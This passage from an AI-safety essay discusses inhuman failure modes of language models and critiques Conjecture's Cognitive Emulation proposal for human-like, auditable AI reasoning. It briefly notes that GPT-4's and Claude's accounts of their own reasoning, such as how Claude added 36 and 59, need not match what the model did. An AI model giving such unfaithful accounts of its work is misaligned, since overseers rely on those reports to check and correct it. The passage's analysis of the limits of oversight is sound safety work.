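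The grid puzzles provide an example with text. One puzzle required removing the top and bottom objects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro instead proposed sorting the objects by size, then by color number, and removing the first two. The text version represents each color by a digit, which gives the colors an order that nobody looking at the picture would see. Gemini's rule used this order, which has nothing to do with the puzzle. The rule fitted all the examples but gave the wrong answer for the new grid.

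Gibberish prompts are the nearest equivalent among the inhuman failures. Llama 3 70B could learn from garbled instructions, but much of the information was in keywords that people can also recognize. Many gibberish prompts also stop working when they lose a single token, which suggests that they depend on a coincidence in one model more than on a general pattern in language.

Hidden regularities explain little about the other failures. The higher probability of "own" after "a bridge of their" is a regularity that people also know. In the reversal curse, a model fails to use a regularity that people find obvious.

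### Systems meant to reason as people do

These errors matter for safety proposals that depend on AI reasoning the way people do. *Cognitive Emulation* (2023), from the AI company Conjecture, calls for systems that are good at chess for the same reasons people are. When in doubt, such a system should fall back on "human-like failure modes", which society has long experience managing.

Training on human text has clearly not given language models this property, and Conjecture does not expect it to. *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, 2024) describes AI cognition as very different from human cognition and inscrutable to people. On the podcast Clearer Thinking in 2023, Connor Leahy, Conjecture's founder, proposed building software from many components and recording the reasoning behind each result, so that a user could check any step. He contrasted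 this with GPT-4's explanations, which need not match what the model did. Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59 has the same problem.

However, Leahy would still use language models for the parts of the work that people do by intuition, though Conjecture recommends using them "sparingly". A record might show that a component read four options and chose B, but not that it would have chosen A if the options had been in another order. A reviewer who expects human mistakes might never check for this. Developers could shuffle the options and reword the questions for every component, but they can test only the variables they know about.

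One commenter on the proposal thought it sounded more like a wish than a research agenda. In *Questions about Conjecure's CoEm proposal*, Orpheus16 and NicholasKees (2023) asked for examples of the components Conjecture had in mind. Leahy replied that a post with answers would follow within weeks, and a later commenter asked whether he still planned to write it.

*A response to Conjecture's CoEm proposal* grants that human-like intelligence is possible, since people have it, but asks why a system held at human level would be safer than a black box. It quotes Leahy as saying that changing some variables could make such a system superhuman, with deadly results. Leahy also says that cognitive emulation would not solve alignment, because such a system would still carry out a harmful request.
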